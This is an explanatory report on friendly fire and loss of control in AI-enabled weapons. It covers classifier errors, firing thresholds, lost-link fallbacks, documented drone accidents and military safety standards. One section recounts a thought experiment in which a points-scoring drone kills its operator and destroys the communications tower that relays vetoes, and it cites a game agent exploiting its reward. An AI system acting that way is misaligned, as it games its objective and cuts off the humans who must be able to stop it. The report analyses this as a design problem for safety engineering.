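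Every position on such a map is out of date to some degree. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second whose last report is 30 seconds old may be 300 metres from its symbol, in any direction. A weapon that holds fire within 100 metres of each friendly symbol could therefore hit that vehicle even when working as designed. Designers could make the protected circle grow with the age of the report, but after five minutes without an update its radius would be three kilometres, and the weapon might not be allowed to fire anywhere.

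A fresh report can be wrong too, for instance when a jammer feeds false signals to a satellite navigation receiver. The shooter can also get a position wrong. On 17 February 1991, according to the congressional auditor GAO, an American Apache helicopter commander read the wrong grid coordinate on his navigation system and mistakenly located two American armoured vehicles exactly where ground troops had reported the enemy. The ground commander relied on the false position, so the extra human check did not catch the mistake.

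Sometimes the information needed to identify a friendly drone exists but never reaches the people with the guns. *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) reports that Russian units have been shooting down their own drones partly because nobody tells mobile fire groups about friendly flight paths. It also reports that soldiers pass the wreckage off as Ukrainian to collect a reward, which gives them a reason to shoot before identifying a drone. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in the story, though it draws on Russian-language reporting.

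Outdated location data can also get civilians killed. A US missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building stood inside a military compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times reports that people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. If so, better image recognition in the missile would not have helped unless someone had programmed it to look for signs of a school.

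### Recognising an object without its help

Classifiers are usually better at recognising a type of object than at telling whose it is. A program may calculate a 98% probability that an object is a T-72 tank, but that is not the probability that the tank is hostile. Recognising the type was often enough during the Cold War, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact used different weapons. It was no longer enough in the 1991 Gulf War, when Syria, a coalition partner, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same aircraft as France. Russia and Ukraine both still use Soviet-designed vehicles and fly civilian drones.

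Finer details can help when two air forces fly the same type of aircraft, since they may fit it with different engines, weapons or radars. To use these differences, a classifier needs data on dozens of aircraft, in several configurations and from every angle. Allies may not want to share that data, and an enemy who obtains it can learn which features to disguise.

Radio emissions are becoming less useful for telling friendly drones from enemy ones. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Ukrainian official announced the first confirmed interception of an autonomous version of Russia's Molniya strike drone, which has no operator and emits no signal for a detector to pick up. A friendly drone that flies without a radio link also emits no radio signal. As both sides field such drones, defenders will have to rely more on shape, sound,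 flight path and direction.

Behaviour is an unreliable guide to allegiance. During the Gulf War, American troops mistook some lost American personnel carriers for Iraqi ones because the carriers were moving across the general direction of the advance. Air-defence crews in training exercises were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if the previous one had attacked them. A program doesn't feel fear, but one that judges targets by where they are and how they move will make the same mistake as the troops in the Gulf War.

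An enemy can also try to fool the classifier. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a program that labeled an apple as an iPod after researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on the apple. Military decoys are usually meant to waste an attacker's ammunition, but it would be worse for a human-robot team if false markings made an enemy vehicle look friendly or a decoy drew fire towards nearby friendly troops.

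### Unfamiliar conditions and false confidence

A classifier learns from examples, and its error rate may rise sharply when conditions differ from those in the examples. The difference, which statisticians call distribution shift, might be a new sensor, a new viewing angle, snow, smoke or camouflage. It is hard to avoid in war because an army has far more pictures of its own vehicles on a range than of enemy vehicles in battle.

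*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports an experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. A target-recognition program worked at first, when its sensor viewed the ground at a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop in accuracy.

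Simpson was more worried that the program's confidence stayed at 90% when it was right only about one time in four. A well-calibrated program would be right about nine times in ten at that confidence. A rule to fire only above a threshold such as 85% could have let most of the errors through, and an operator seeing 90% on a screen would have had little reason to object. Simpson attributed the failure to the wrong training data.

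Machine vision has improved a great deal in the five years since that experiment, but camouflage still causes trouble. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden. His company leaves the final strike to an operator. His figure covers missed targets and doesn't measure how often the software picks out a Ukrainian vehicle by mistake.

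The same article cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, on the American targeting system Maven. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are a poor guide to how the current system performs. They also combine missed targets with false alarms, though it is mainly false alarms that lead to friendly fire.

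Ukraine has had more success against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against its cities. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a new interceptor system automates 95% of the interception process and has worked against Shaheds in combat. The 95% measures how much of the process is automated, not how often the system is right. A Shahed on its way to a city is probably easier to recognise than a camouflaged vehicle near the front, where both sides' equipment is mixed together.

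### Why an accurate classifier can still hit many friends

Suppose a weapon searches an area with 100 vehicles, 10 of them hostile and 90 friendly. Its classifier labels 95% of the hostile vehicles as targets, but also 2% of the friendly ones (its false-positive rate). If the weapon fires at every vehicle labeled a target, it attacks an average of 9.5 hostile vehicles (0.95 × 10) and 1.8 friendly ones (0.02 × 90). So 1.8 of its 11.3 attacks, or 16%, are friendly fire. If the false-positive rate were 10%, it would attack nine friendly vehicles on average, and 49% of its attacks would be friendly fire.

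In general, if *h* is the hostile share of the vehicles, *d* the share of hostile vehicles that the classifier finds and *f* its false-positive rate, then

friendly share of attacks = *f*(1 − *h*) / [*f*(1 − *h*) + *dh*].

The mix of hostile and friendly vehicles matters as much as the quality of the classifier. With 90 hostile vehicles and 10 friendly ones, the classifier with the 2% rate would cause friendly fire in only about 0.2% of attacks. The same software can therefore perform very well deep in enemy territory and badly next to friendly infantry. Human-robot teams face the higher risk because they deliberately place the weapon among friendly troops.

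To bring friendly fire down to 1% of attacks in the original example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, or roughly one friendly vehicle in 940 mistaken for an enemy. Confirming a rate that low would take a great many trials.

These averages also don't show how errors cluster. If a classifier mistakes one allied truck for a missile launcher, it will probably make the same mistake about every truck of that type in the convoy. An average of 1.8 friendly vehicles per search could therefore come from many searches with no friendly fire and a few in which the weapon attacks many friendly vehicles.

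### Tower 22

The opposite error is to treat an enemy as harmless. On 28 January 2024 an enemy drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three US soldiers and wounding more than 70. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), published the next day, quoted two unnamed officials who said the troops might have confused the enemy drone with an American one that was returning to base at the same time.

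By early February, a preliminary military investigation had concluded instead that the base never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low for an old radar, according to The Intercept (2024). But the Army's full investigation found that the radar did show an unknown object approaching about four minutes before the explosion, according to a *Washington Post* account carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). The watch team and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it landed. Team members told investigators they had not seen an attack drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. The investigation blamed their "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft."

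The friendly drone probably contributed as a distraction, and the attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the friendly drone's landing. The published findings include no instance of anyone identifying the enemy drone as American, but the Army withheld more than half of the report.

If the soldiers had identified the drone correctly, they could have sounded the alarm and given the base's 350 troops, most of whom were asleep, four minutes to take cover. The soldiers still might not have been able to shoot the drone down, because their only defences against drones were electronic systems meant to disable or divert them. Four months earlier, the Army had rejected a request for a weapon that could shoot drones down.

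### Where to set the firing threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the weapon fires. Raising that threshold spares more friends but lets more enemies through, so no setting gets rid of both errors.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *F* the cost of attacking a friend and *M* the cost of letting an enemy through. Firing risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding fire risks *pM*. Leaving aside the price of the missile, firing is the better choice when

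*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If letting an enemy through is nine times as bad as hitting a friend, it makes sense to fire at anything with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. The threshold rises to 90% if hitting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy through. This rule works only if *p*, the estimated chance that the target is hostile, is accurate, and Simpson's program would have gotten it badly wrong.

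Armed forces reason in much the same way without the algebra. The Office of Technology Assessment says that defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat, because one attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. It says that pilots defending a large area hold fire until they have positive evidence of an enemy, because another layer of defence may stop an intruder they let pass. The Gettysburg was protecting a carrier, which helps explain why a missing IFF reply was so dangerous for the returning jets.

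Sounding an alarm should require much less certainty that an object is hostile than firing a missile. At Tower 22, a false alarm would have disturbed the sleep of 350 people, so even a small chance that the object was hostile would have justified an alarm.

People also lower their threshold when they feel threatened. In air-defence training, crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, because an aircraft was very close before they could fire. An armed robot can wait longer because it has no crew to protect, but this advantage shrinks when it is guarding soldiers, since waiting puts them at risk.

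The table compares three settings of an imaginary classifier on the same 10 hostile and 90 friendly vehicles, assuming that every attack on a friend destroys one vehicle. The last two columns add those losses to the damage done by the enemies the weapon misses.

| Setting | Hostile vehicles found | False-positive rate | Friends attacked | Enemies missed | Total losses if each missed enemy destroys one vehicle | Total losses if each destroys five |
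|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 10% | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 | 15.9 |
| Very strict | 20% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 8 | 8.1 | 40.1 |

When each missed enemy destroys one vehicle, the strict setting loses the fewest vehicles, and an even stricter one loses more. The Office of Technology Assessment drew the same kind of curve for precautions against friendly fire, with total casualties falling at first and then rising as the enemy takes advantage of the delay. When each missed enemy destroys five vehicles, the lenient setting loses the fewest, even though almost half of its attacks hit friends. Few soldiers would agree to work beside such a weapon. Self-interest would not be their only good reason to refuse, because friendly fire also damages morale and cooperation, and the table covers only vehicle losses.

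Better sensors can reduce both errors, but longer-range weapons offset some of the gain. An Army officer complained in DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999), "Our weapons can kill at a greater range than we can identify a target." He said that waiting until the target was close enough to be sure would give up that advantage.

How reliable a classifier must be also depends on what other checks are made before an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that 90% reliability would be adequate for a final check added to existing procedures, but "disastrous" for one that replaced them. If existing checks catch nine out of ten mistaken attacks and the new one catches nine out of ten of the rest, one in 100 gets through. With the new check alone, one in ten does. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which is unlikely if the operator and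 the classifier rely on the same blurred image.

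## What happens when the link to the operator fails or the machine does not obey?

An operator who has correctly recognised a friendly vehicle must still order the machine to hold fire. That order usually travels by radio, which often fails in war, and the machine's software may mishandle an order that does arrive. When a machine no longer receives its operator's commands, it has a lost link and starts its fallback behaviour, which is whatever its programmers set it to do when it can't carry on as planned. They had to choose that behaviour without knowing where the machine would be when the link failed or who would be nearby.

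### How a link fails

Most drone radios need a fairly clear line between the two antennas, so hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block the signal. Over flat ground, the greatest range in kilometres is about 4.12(√*a* + √*b*), where *a* and *b* are the heights of the two antennas in metres. An operator with a 10-metre mast can therefore reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 kilometres away, but only from about 22 kilometres once the drone descends to 5 metres. This makes the link especially likely to fail at the end of an attack, when the operator has a last chance to call it off.

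A jammer drowns out the operator's signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a drone 10 kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the noise 100 times as strongly as the commands. The operator's receiver is much farther from the jammer than the drone is, so it may still pick up the drone's video. The operator could then see the drone flying towards friendly troops but be unable to turn it away.

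Spoofing, or sending false satellite navigation signals, shifts the machine's estimate of its position without disrupting the command link. While the link works, the operator may notice that the camera view doesn't match the map. Once the link fails, nobody can correct the error, and a machine that is supposed to return to base will steer for the wrong place.

Links also fail without enemy interference. A badly configured network can be overloaded by its own messages, and two programs that each work well alone can fail to pass commands to each other. Both problems appear in the accidents below.

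### How a machine detects the loss

Radio silence is not a reliable sign that the link has failed, because an operator who is happy with what the machine is doing may send no commands for minutes. The control station therefore usually sends a heartbeat, a short message repeated at fixed intervals, say five times a second, whether or not the operator touches the controls. Each heartbeat resets a timer on the machine. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the machine treats the link as lost and starts its fallback. The heartbeats need a serial number and an authentication code. Otherwise an enemy could replay old heartbeats, as with IFF challenges, while blocking the real commands.

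A heartbeat proves only that the part of the system that sends it is working. If the operator's control software freezes but the radio unit keeps sending heartbeats, the machine still detects a working link even though nobody can control it. Sending the heartbeat from the software that handles the commands is safer. The machine should also acknowledge what it receives, so that an operator who orders it to stop can see whether the order arrived.

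### How long to wait

A short timeout makes the machine start its fallback at every brief dropout, for instance whenever it drives behind a wall. A long one lets it carry on for longer with nobody able to stop it. Suppose a ground robot moves at 2 metres a second and suffers 60 dropouts an hour, with lengths that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 seconds. Most dropouts are then short and a few are much longer. If the robot stops after a timeout of *T* seconds,

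needless stops an hour = 60 × e^(−*T*/3)

longest blind travel = 2*T* metres.

Blind travel here means movement while the operator's commands can't get through. The table also shows the total for an hour, which is the average blind travel per dropout multiplied by 60.

| Timeout | Needless stops an hour | Longest blind travel in one dropout | Total blind travel in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11 | 10 metres | about 290 metres |
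| 10 seconds | 2 | 20 metres | about 350 metres |
| 15 seconds | 0.4 | 30 metres | about 360 metres |

A robot that travels thirty metres can pass right through an infantry squad's position. But with the 5-second timeout, the robot stops about every five minutes, and soldiers who have to wait for it under fire will be tempted to lengthen the timeout or switch it off. The timeout hardly changes how much the robot drives without a link in total, because most dropouts end within five seconds and the robot keeps driving through those.

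Slowing down early avoids much of this trade-off. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres a second after one second without a signal and stops after 15, it travels at most 9 metres without contact (2 + 14 × 0.5). Each hour, it still makes only 0.4 needless stops, though it slows down about 43 times.

The weapon can also have a shorter timeout than the wheels. A robot could hold fire at the first missed heartbeat and keep driving for several seconds. An arming interlock, which blocks firing unless set conditions are met, could enforce the hold. But a jammer could then stop the gun from firing at any time, which is bad for soldiers who rely on the gun for cover.

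The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that dropout lengths follow an exponential distribution. A robot that has had no signal for 15 seconds is probably behind a hill or near a jammer, and may stay cut off for a long time. Under the exponential distribution, though, its dropout would last only another 3 seconds on average, the same as one that has just begun. Designers need measurements from the kind of ground where the robot will work, but those measurements won't cover jammers the enemy has not yet used.

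### Stop, loiter, return, finish or self-destruct

Stopping a ground robot or a boat protects the rest of the team only if they know it has stopped and can avoid it. Stopping is dangerous when others need the space. A robot that stalls on a narrow bridge can block a unit's withdrawal, and soldiers who climb out to push it aside do so under fire. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to videos obtained by Reuters.

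A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so when it loses its link it may loiter, circling until the link returns. This works well in peacetime, when most dropouts are short and controllers can keep other traffic away. In battle, the circling aircraft may be in the path of friendly jets or artillery shells. If the link stays down and the aircraft has no other fallback, it will come down wherever its fuel runs out, possibly with live weapons aboard and friendly troops below.

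Many aircraft are therefore set to return to base, either at once or after circling for a while. An armed drone that does this approaches its own lines from the enemy's side, perhaps with a dead radio and on a route the air defences haven't been told about. It looks like an attack to a nervous crew on the ground, as the returning Tornado did in 2003. If the crew doesn't shoot it down, the people at the landing site have to deal with a loaded weapon they can't command, and an enemy may have followed it there.

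The machine could instead finish its task. This is reasonable when an operator has already chosen a fixed target far from friendly troops. The Pentagon's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing communications. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment describes drones that can complete their mission after jamming cuts off the operator. The danger is that friendly troops may reach the target between the operator's choice and the strike. If infantry capture a trench five minutes earlier than planned, a drone already on its way there is now attacking them, and the operator who knows this can't call it off.

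Self-destruction keeps a machine from straying far and makes it harder for the enemy to study. However, the machine must carry a charge that could go off near the launch crew, and the debris could cause harm where it lands. A false alarm also destroys a working machine. With a 5-second timeout, the robot in the example would blow itself up after about five minutes on average. According to the formula, a timeout of only about 33 seconds would reduce this to one false self-destruction in 1,000 hours, but a single hill that blocked the radio for a minute would still trigger one.

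Russia appears to have used a crewed jet to destroy a drone that it could no longer control. On 5 October 2024, an S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone the size of a fighter, came down near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine, about 20 kilometres from the front. The jet that shot it down appears to have been an Su-57, Russia's most advanced fighter, which the drone was designed to fly with, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* (Kostina and Kizilov, 2024) reports that British military intelligence also concluded that they had lost control. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had officially explained the incident when the BBC published its article.

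If the analysts are right, the shot was deliberate and so not friendly fire, but it still put the Russian side at risk. The pilot had to follow a 20-tonne drone into a Ukrainian air-defence zone, perhaps while trying to restore contact, and then attack it. Ukrainian investigators quickly reached the wreckage, so the shot didn't keep the technology secret. A working self-destruct charge might have spared the pilot the chase, but the designers would have had to trust it on every flight beside a crewed jet.

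No single fallback suits a whole mission. A drone might sensibly return if it loses its link soon after launch, finish the attack if it is seconds from a target that an operator has just confirmed, and otherwise fly to an empty area and come down there. The people around it need to know which behaviour applies at each stage. Even a well-chosen fallback can injure someone if half of a platoon expects a robot that has lost its link to stay put and it reverses towards them.

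### When the fallback fails

A fallback is also software and can have its own faults. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its programming should have brought it back to base, according to FlightGlobal (2010). Instead, the helicopter flew 23 miles in roughly the opposite direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it was still about 40 miles from the city. The operators switched to a second ground control station, regained control and landed it.

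The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. The link was then too poor to carry new instructions.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events comes first. It is hard to find by testing, since the command and the link loss may cause trouble only when they occur within a very short interval of each other. The Navy's Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since late 2006. One defence is to let only an explicit order to resume cancel a fallback, and to require the machine to acknowledge that order before it acts.

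One part of the fallback did work. The helicopter's transponder broadcast a code for lost communications, so air traffic controllers knew the aircraft had lost its link to the operator, and the Navy stayed in touch with the civil aviation authorities. In a battle, the same broadcast would help friendly gunners avoid hitting a wandering drone, but it would also help enemy gunners target it.

In an earlier failure over Afghanistan, an MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that can carry missiles and bombs, also failed to follow its lost-link procedure, and its operators could not regain control. A crewed American fighter shot it down with a missile before it could cross the border, according to The Register. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) dates this to September 2009.

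### When a command goes wrong

On 16 November 2013, controllers at Point Mugu in California flew a BQM-74, a jet-powered target drone about four metres long, straight at the cruiser USS Chancellorsville to exercise the ship's missile defences. The controllers ordered the drone to turn away, but it kept going and hit the ship. NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports that the drone punched a three-foot hole in the hull and started a fire that gave two sailors minor burns. The repairs took about six months and cost $30 million.

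The Navy's investigation report, which USNI News (2014) published, put much of the blame on the control system. According to passages quoted in Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), an incorrect configuration caused a surge of network messages and made the system unstable. The system also used crowded radio frequencies that were prone to interference. The controllers knew it had failed or malfunctioned several times that day, but they launched the drone anyway and did not tell the ship's crew.

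People on the ship could also have prevented the collision. The cruiser's weapons system recommended firing at the drone, but the crew ignored it. In earlier exercises, their displays had kept showing drones as inbound for a while after the drones turned away, so a track heading straight for the ship looked normal. The test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds after the impact. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, blamed a "false confidence in the system" for the slow reaction. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had trusted their machine too much, this crew distrusted a machine that was right. Both misread a track because they relied on what experience or training had taught them such a track usually meant.

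The plan for the exercise also had an unsafe default. The drone would hit the ship unless a command got through, so any failure in the chain would lead to a collision. If the planners had aimed it to pass a mile away, the test would have been less realistic, but a lost command would have meant losing only some data. An armed robot should likewise default to safe behavior when it receives no message, and do something dangerous only when it receives one.

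In another accident, on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone boat suddenly accelerated past it and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the drone boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy would not say whether the command came from a person or a malfunction.

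Reuters, citing a person with direct knowledge, attributes both this accident and the July collision to a mix of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused, without saying why, a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. These programmes often combine one firm's vehicle with another's software, which creates a second link inside the machine. If that link fails, the failure may not be visible from the operator's radio link or its heartbeat.

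### Why armies remove the link

Bondar and Mande of CSIS describe the constant link to an operator as the "one critical weakness" that today's uncrewed systems share. If jamming stops seven out of ten drones, drones that need no radio could reach the target area more than three times as often. Removing the radio also leaves the enemy no signal to detect or trace back to the operator.

Some ways of countering jamming still let an operator choose the target. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, although the cable adds weight and can snag or break. Both also use software that locks on to a target after an operator has chosen it and guides the drone through the last part of the attack. A drone with this software is still a semi-autonomous weapon, but the operator may be unable to call off the attack in its final seconds. Letting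 a drone search for its own targets without a link is a much bigger step, because no person confirms what it has found or can recall it.

Ukraine may have tried this in combat around the middle of 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked Russian soldiers without human input. The only source is the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose account became public in June 2026. As a manufacturer, he has an interest in making such a claim. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and its official position is that it doesn't field such weapons.

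*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If that is accurate, Ukrainian soldiers were safe from the drones only because they were outside that area. Armies have long used artillery this way, clearing their own people out of an area before firing into it. But an artillery commander can stop the next salvo if a patrol reports that it is lost, whereas nobody could have stopped these drones after launch.

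The better-documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising an investigation by the *New York Times*, reports that the drone was one of about six Molniyas flying together, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from these attacks found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Nvidia doesn't sell the minicomputers in Russia, but resellers do, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

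One computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read its contents. They found terrain images, which would let the drone check its course without satellite navigation, and code that they said showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack. They think an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station, where it chooses a target itself, such as a propane tank.

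This evidence is much stronger than a single manufacturer's claim, but it has gaps. It comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story. They showed reporters two wrecked drones with the Nvidia computers inside, but the published article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. How autonomous the attack was is also arguable. If an operator chose the gas station and the drone only chose which tank to hit, some lawyers might call the tanks a "specific target group" and the weapon semi-autonomous, though there would still have been no way to recall it.

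It is also unclear whether the software chose the wrong target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering. If so, a flying error was the immediate cause of the deaths. An operator with a working video link might have steered around the building, but the attack would still have endangered people at the gas station the operators had chosen to hit.

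Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming has cut a drone off from its operator, only what people entered before launch can count in deciding who is responsible. To avoid harming friendly troops, the drone must also rely on positions entered before launch, which may be out of date because a soldier can walk more than a kilometre during a 20-minute flight.

Small Wars Journal adds that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which would make it hard to investigate an attack that was unlawful or killed the army's own soldiers. The Zaporizhzhia drones did leave evidence, partly because several of them failed to explode. But a list of what a drone was trained to attack doesn't show what its camera saw in the last few seconds. An army could fit a protected recorder, but it would add weight and the enemy might find it first.

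More such attacks are likely. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. It adds that there were no reports of deaths from those tests as of August.

### When the machine has the wrong goal

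Control can also fail while the link works and the software runs exactly as written. If the machine's goal leaves out something its operator cares about, the machine can do harm by carrying out its instructions. For example, a drone told only to destroy a propane tank may harm people next to the tank.

The most famous story about a machine disobeying its operator is a thought experiment that news reports presented as the result of a simulation. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which made it lose points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The day after the story spread, the Air Force spokesperson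 Ann Stefanek said that it was a thought experiment and that no such simulation had been run (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*).

The story is therefore no evidence of what a military drone would do. The reasoning behind it is sound, though, and programs have exploited badly written goals in much less dramatic ways. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

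The imaginary drone would behave as it did because that earned it the most points. Suppose there are 10 missile sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. The drone scores 7 if it obeys and 10 if it kills the operator and destroys every site. If the trainers deduct 5 points for killing the operator, that option scores only 5, so obeying scores higher. But the drone can still score 10 by destroying the tower, because nobody thought to penalise that. The trainers could add a penalty for destroying the tower, but they would then have to think of every other way the drone could block the operator's orders.

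A better scheme would award points only for attacks that the operator has approved. A drone that cut the link would then get no approvals and score nothing. However, a drone could still score more by making doubtful targets look certain on the operator's screen.

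## Which failsafes can stop a weapon from harming its own team?

Failsafes are features that bring a system to a less dangerous condition when something fails. Designers fit them because better-written goals would not protect soldiers from a broken part, a false radar track or an operator's mistake. Each failsafe handles some failures but introduces new ones, usually because a device that can stop a weapon from firing will sometimes stop it when the team needs it to fire.

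### Ranking the hazards

American weapon programmes choose their failsafes through hazard analysis, a systematic assessment of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the method.

Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and any accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A further level, "eliminated", applies only to hazards that can no longer occur.

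If a ground robot's gun might hit a soldier in its own squad, the severity is catastrophic. Under the standard's matrix, the risk is high if the accident is likely to happen at some point in the robot's life, serious if it is unlikely but possible, and medium if it is improbable. The rating never falls to low, however good the safeguards are. It also doesn't distinguish between an error that kills one soldier and an error that is shared by a whole swarm and kills thirty.

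The standard ranks remedies by how well they work. The best is a design without the hazard, which here means a robot without a gun. The second best is a less dangerous design, such as a gun with a shorter range, and the third is a protective device, such as one that blocks the trigger when a friend is in the way. Warnings are fourth, and procedures and training are last. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone where an accident could kill or seriously injure people.

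Engineers can't estimate software's failure rate from past records, as they can for a bearing or a pump, so the standard classes software by how much control it has. The top class, "autonomous", covers software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing can detect a fault and step in to prevent an accident. In the next class down, an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. The Pentagon's weapons directive uses "autonomous" differently, based on who selects the target.

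If an accident could kill, both classes require a programme to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. One independent safety mechanism therefore doesn't excuse a programme from checking the code. A programme that skips this work must record the software's contribution to risk as high, but officials can still formally accept that risk.

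Analysing code is of limited use for a neural network, whose behaviour comes mostly from learned numbers rather than from code a programmer wrote. In a 2023 briefing, Green noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. According to DeLuca, a review had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, and a new edition was to follow if the reviewers recommended one. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version.

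### What counts as a safe state

A failsafe must put the weapon into a safe state, and which state is safe depends on what the weapon is doing. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for the current task and surroundings. For example, having weapons armed is unsafe during transport but safe, "except to the enemy", during an attack.

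A robot on patrol can usually hold fire when something breaks, because the soldiers around it have weapons of their own. Engineers call a design that shuts down after a fault fail-safe. A gun that defends a ship against a missile a few seconds away has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault, perhaps with fewer functions. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, writes that the record of automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun shows a need for safeguards against fratricide, among other dangers. But a safeguard that just switches the gun off may let the missile sink the ship.

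Designers can reduce the risks of missing a real attack and of firing on a harmless aircraft by using several channels, each with its own sensor and computer, that vote on whether to fire. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real attacks and wrongly votes to fire on one in 1,000 harmless aircraft, and that the channels' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Real attacks missed | Harmless aircraft fired on |
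|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 2% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two channels, either can fire | 0.01% | about 1 in 500 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | about 0.03% | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

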